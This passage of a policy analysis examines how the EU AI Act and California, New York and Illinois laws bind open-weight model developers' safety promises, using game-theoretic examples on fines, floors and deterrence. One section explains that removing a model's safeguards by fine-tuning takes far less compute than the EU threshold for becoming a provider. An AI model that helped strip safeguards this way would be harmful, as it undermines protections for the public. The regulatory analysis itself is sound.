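Legal safety floors for both the developer and the specialist raise safety and leave both better off. A voluntary agreement for each to add 0.55 would fail, although both want it. Once the developer had added 0.55, the specialist would earn 0.800 by adding only 0.50, compared with 0.798 by keeping its promise. The developer can foresee this, and it would earn slightly less by adding 0.55 when the specialist adds 0.50 than by adding only 0.50 itself. The law works as a commitment device because each side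 can rely on the other's contribution before making its own.

Stricter floors can help even more. With floors of 1 and 2, safety doubles to 2 and each side earns 1. With floors above 2 and 4, both sides would lose money and leave the market.

This gives AI companies a reason to ask for regulation, but the result depends on customers paying for safety, and much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people who aren't customers. The game also assumes that the specialist can only add safety and that the penalties for breaking a safety floor are strict enough to guarantee compliance. Neither assumption holds for misusers, so the result is more useful for setting rules for a developer and a hospital software company than for preventing misuse.

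### What the EU requires of open models

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties for models on the developer, or "provider". The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four basic duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must prepare technical documents for regulators, prepare separate documents for firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

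Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and its weights and information on its architecture and use must be public, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

The exemption makes publishing cheaper, but firms that build on an exempt model lose the guarantee that its documents will be kept up to date. Other providers must update their documents for as long as the model is in use. This duty is the closest thing in these rules to a binding maintenance promise, though it doesn't cover repairs to the model.

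Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's guidelines treat a licence that requires payment for commercial use as monetisation, which ends the exemption. Moonshot's K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open would probably be excluded because of their terms for large hosts. Putting a model on an open repository doesn't by itself count as monetisation, according to a passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

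The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B, published in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Like the openness threshold in Qiu and colleagues' model, the exemption rewards developers for releasing models openly, but it doesn't cover the strongest models.

Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, test their models against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties make parts of two promises legally binding, because a developer must test its models for safety and must guard any weights it withholds. But the Act doesn't forbid developers to publish a systemic-risk model or require them to keep a promise to release one.

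### When a modifier becomes a provider

A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's guidelines judge this mainly by the computing power used for the fine-tuning, and set the threshold at one third of what the original training used. If the firm can't know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

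Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 300 million tokens of text. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the same attack on Llama 3.1 405B would take about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. The threshold for that model is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, some 17,000 times as much. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards and upload the result while staying far below the threshold.

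Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that computing power is only an indication of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the underlying question. The guidelines also aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The Commission could try to argue that removing safeguards raises systemic risk however little computing power it takes, but until it does, most modifiers can expect to escape these duties.

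A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes. But if it started from a systemic-risk model, it takes on all the duties for such models.

There are good reasons not to regulate ordinary fine-tuning. A small clinic that adapts a model to its own records couldn't afford the tests that Meta runs. And in the safety-floor game, the rule that backfired was a weak one for specialists. The EU's rules are closer to the fourth row of the table, where a floor on the developer alone raises safety a little but leaves the developer worse off.

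### Will the Commission use its powers?

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could gain €50 million by releasing a model without properly reducing its risks. The maximum fine is €300 million, so the developer will comply if it thinks the chance of paying it is above one in six. It has to consider how the Commission will respond to a breach, just as someone misusing a model considers whether the developer will sue.

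The Commission acted quickly at first. On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training content. The other covered safety and security, including how providers monitor models already on the market, though they can hardly monitor downloaded copies.

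If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Its capacity for this is limited, since the unit responsible had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the work. Firms that build on a model also have a channel for reporting suspected violations by its provider, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. This could help with promises that only those firms can check, such as whether a model's documents are accurate.

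Political pressure may weaken the threat of fines. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers early, because the first months would shape what companies expect. Meta is a likely test case because it hasn't signed the voluntary code that other large developers use to show they comply, and must prove its compliance another way.

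Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If the Commission ordered an open-weight model off the EU market, the order could stop the developer and known hosts from offering the model, but it wouldn't affect existing copies.

### State laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but sets no minimum safety standard. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates' revenue.

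If a company's framework rules out publishing a certain kind of model and the company publishes one anyway, the state's Attorney General can sue. This is the closest any of these laws comes to enforcing a promise to withhold a model. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which strengthens some safeguard promises. A developer couldn't lawfully hide test results showing that a modified version of its model would help make biological weapons. But statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, so a developer isn't liable just because a safeguard fails.

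The main weakness is that a company can rewrite its framework. It has to publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days, so it could weaken a rule, publish a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The law binds the company only to its current promise. SB 53 permits revisions like Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" in April 2026. A notice period would help a great deal. If a weaker rule took effect only six months after its publication, a developer couldn't drop the old rule as soon as a rival overtook it.

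The maximum penalty is also small. Legislators reduced it from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The developer in the earlier example stood to gain €50 million, so it would willingly pay the fine unless the state could prove dozens of violations. The damage to its reputation from a public lawsuit might still hurt it more than the fine.

Under the law, a developer assessing catastrophic risk can leave out information that people could easily get elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't excuse a new release by pointing out that a rival's open-weight model already gives out the same dangerous information. This rule is close to Meta's own "net new" test.

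New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026. The text from the New York State Senate is close to California's, and both require developers to obey a published framework and explain any change to it within 30 days. New York developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million after the first violation.

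New York also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. If the developer of an open-weight model were sued after an attack, it could blame whoever removed the safeguards. That may be fair if the developer had warned the public that fine-tuning could remove them, but the excuse would be much weaker if it had advertised the safeguards while knowing they were easy to remove.

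Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The fines are the same as New York's, according to a summary by the software supplier Carahsoft.

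Audits can reveal how a company applies its framework, which outsiders can't otherwise see. Suppose they raise the chance of detecting a breach from 20% to 90%. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty rises from $200,000 to $900,000, which is still far less than a gain of tens of millions. An annual audit may also find a bad decision only months after the weights are public. Requiring an auditor's approval before each open release would protect the public better, but it would also slow harmless releases.

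### Which promises the laws reach

| Law | Promises it helps to bind | Does it reach modifiers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Safeguards and the security of withheld weights, for systemic-risk models | Rarely, since they need about a third of the original computing power |
| California SB 53 | Withholding and safeguards, as far as the developer's framework and public statements go | Probably only those that use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves |
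| New York RAISE Act | The same, from January 2027 | Probably the same |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, with audits from January 2028 | Probably the same |

The state laws are slightly unclear about how much computing power to attribute to a firm that modifies an existing model. A court would more likely count only the firm's own work than the model's whole total, because both California and New York define a developer by the computing power that "the person has used". But Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* points out that the 10²⁶ figure includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a firm that adds a little training to a very large model might worry that it inherits the whole total.

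Few open-weight models may be large enough to fall under these laws. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models of any kind were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In California and New York, smaller companies that train such models must still avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines apply only to large companies.

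None of these laws requires a developer to publish weights by a promised date, keep them available on the original terms or continue to repair them. Firms that want those promises to bind still need a contract or a licence. Legislators could require openness directly, but in the two-period game of incumbent and entrant discussed earlier, such a requirement can lead a developer to raise its prices.

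### Chinese models and American users

As written, the state laws apply to developers anywhere in the world whose models people use in those states. But a state would find it much harder to collect a fine from a company in Beijing than from one with offices and bank accounts in the United States. The EU has made enforcement slightly harder for smaller models, because its open-source exemption lets a foreign developer operate without the European representative whom a regulator would otherwise contact.

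Governments have more power over companies at home. The federal government first tried to control weights in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the weights of some very large closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the department moved to withdraw it that May. By 2026 the concern had turned to Chinese weights entering the country. The White House suggested banning American companies from using them, but the ban doesn't appear to have taken effect by early December.

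Such a ban would be fairly easy to enforce against large, visible users such as Airbnb. An irrevocable licence wouldn't protect them, because it binds only the developer.

Even the possibility of a ban can change firms' decisions. In the hold-up example, a firm spends 4 on fine-tuning, then earns 10 and pays 3 for hosting. It won't invest if it thinks the chance of a ban after fine-tuning but before the product earns anything is above about 43%. A government that wants firms to move away from Chinese models without wasting work already done could set a clear date and let existing products continue for some time. A vague threat discourages investment and leaves firms unsure what they can safely build.

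### Users nobody can identify

Laws aimed at developers don't reach most people who modify weights, so governments also regulate what people do with AI. The Brussels Times reports that, from December 2, 2026, new EU rules ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A business that adapts an open-weight image model to generate such material could break these rules however little computing power it used. The rules have the same aim as a use restriction in a licence, but public authorities enforce them, so enforcement doesn't depend on whether the developer wants to sue.

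Even so, the authorities have to find the offender. In the earlier licence example, an anonymous user gained $1,000 from misuse and faced a one-in-10,000 chance of a $100,000 penalty. The chance would have to rise to one in a hundred to deter that user. Police can demand records from a website that sells access to a harmful model, and may get payment details too. But someone who runs a downloaded model at home needs no account, and the police may learn of the misuse only from its victims.

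Soares reports that some US lawmakers want developers to build in a "kill switch" to shut down their models when the risk becomes severe. Developers could do this for hosted models. They could also put a switch in the software they supply with an open-weight model, but users can run the weights with other software. Such a law would in effect forbid developers to publish the weights of any model it covered, unless it exempted downloaded copies.
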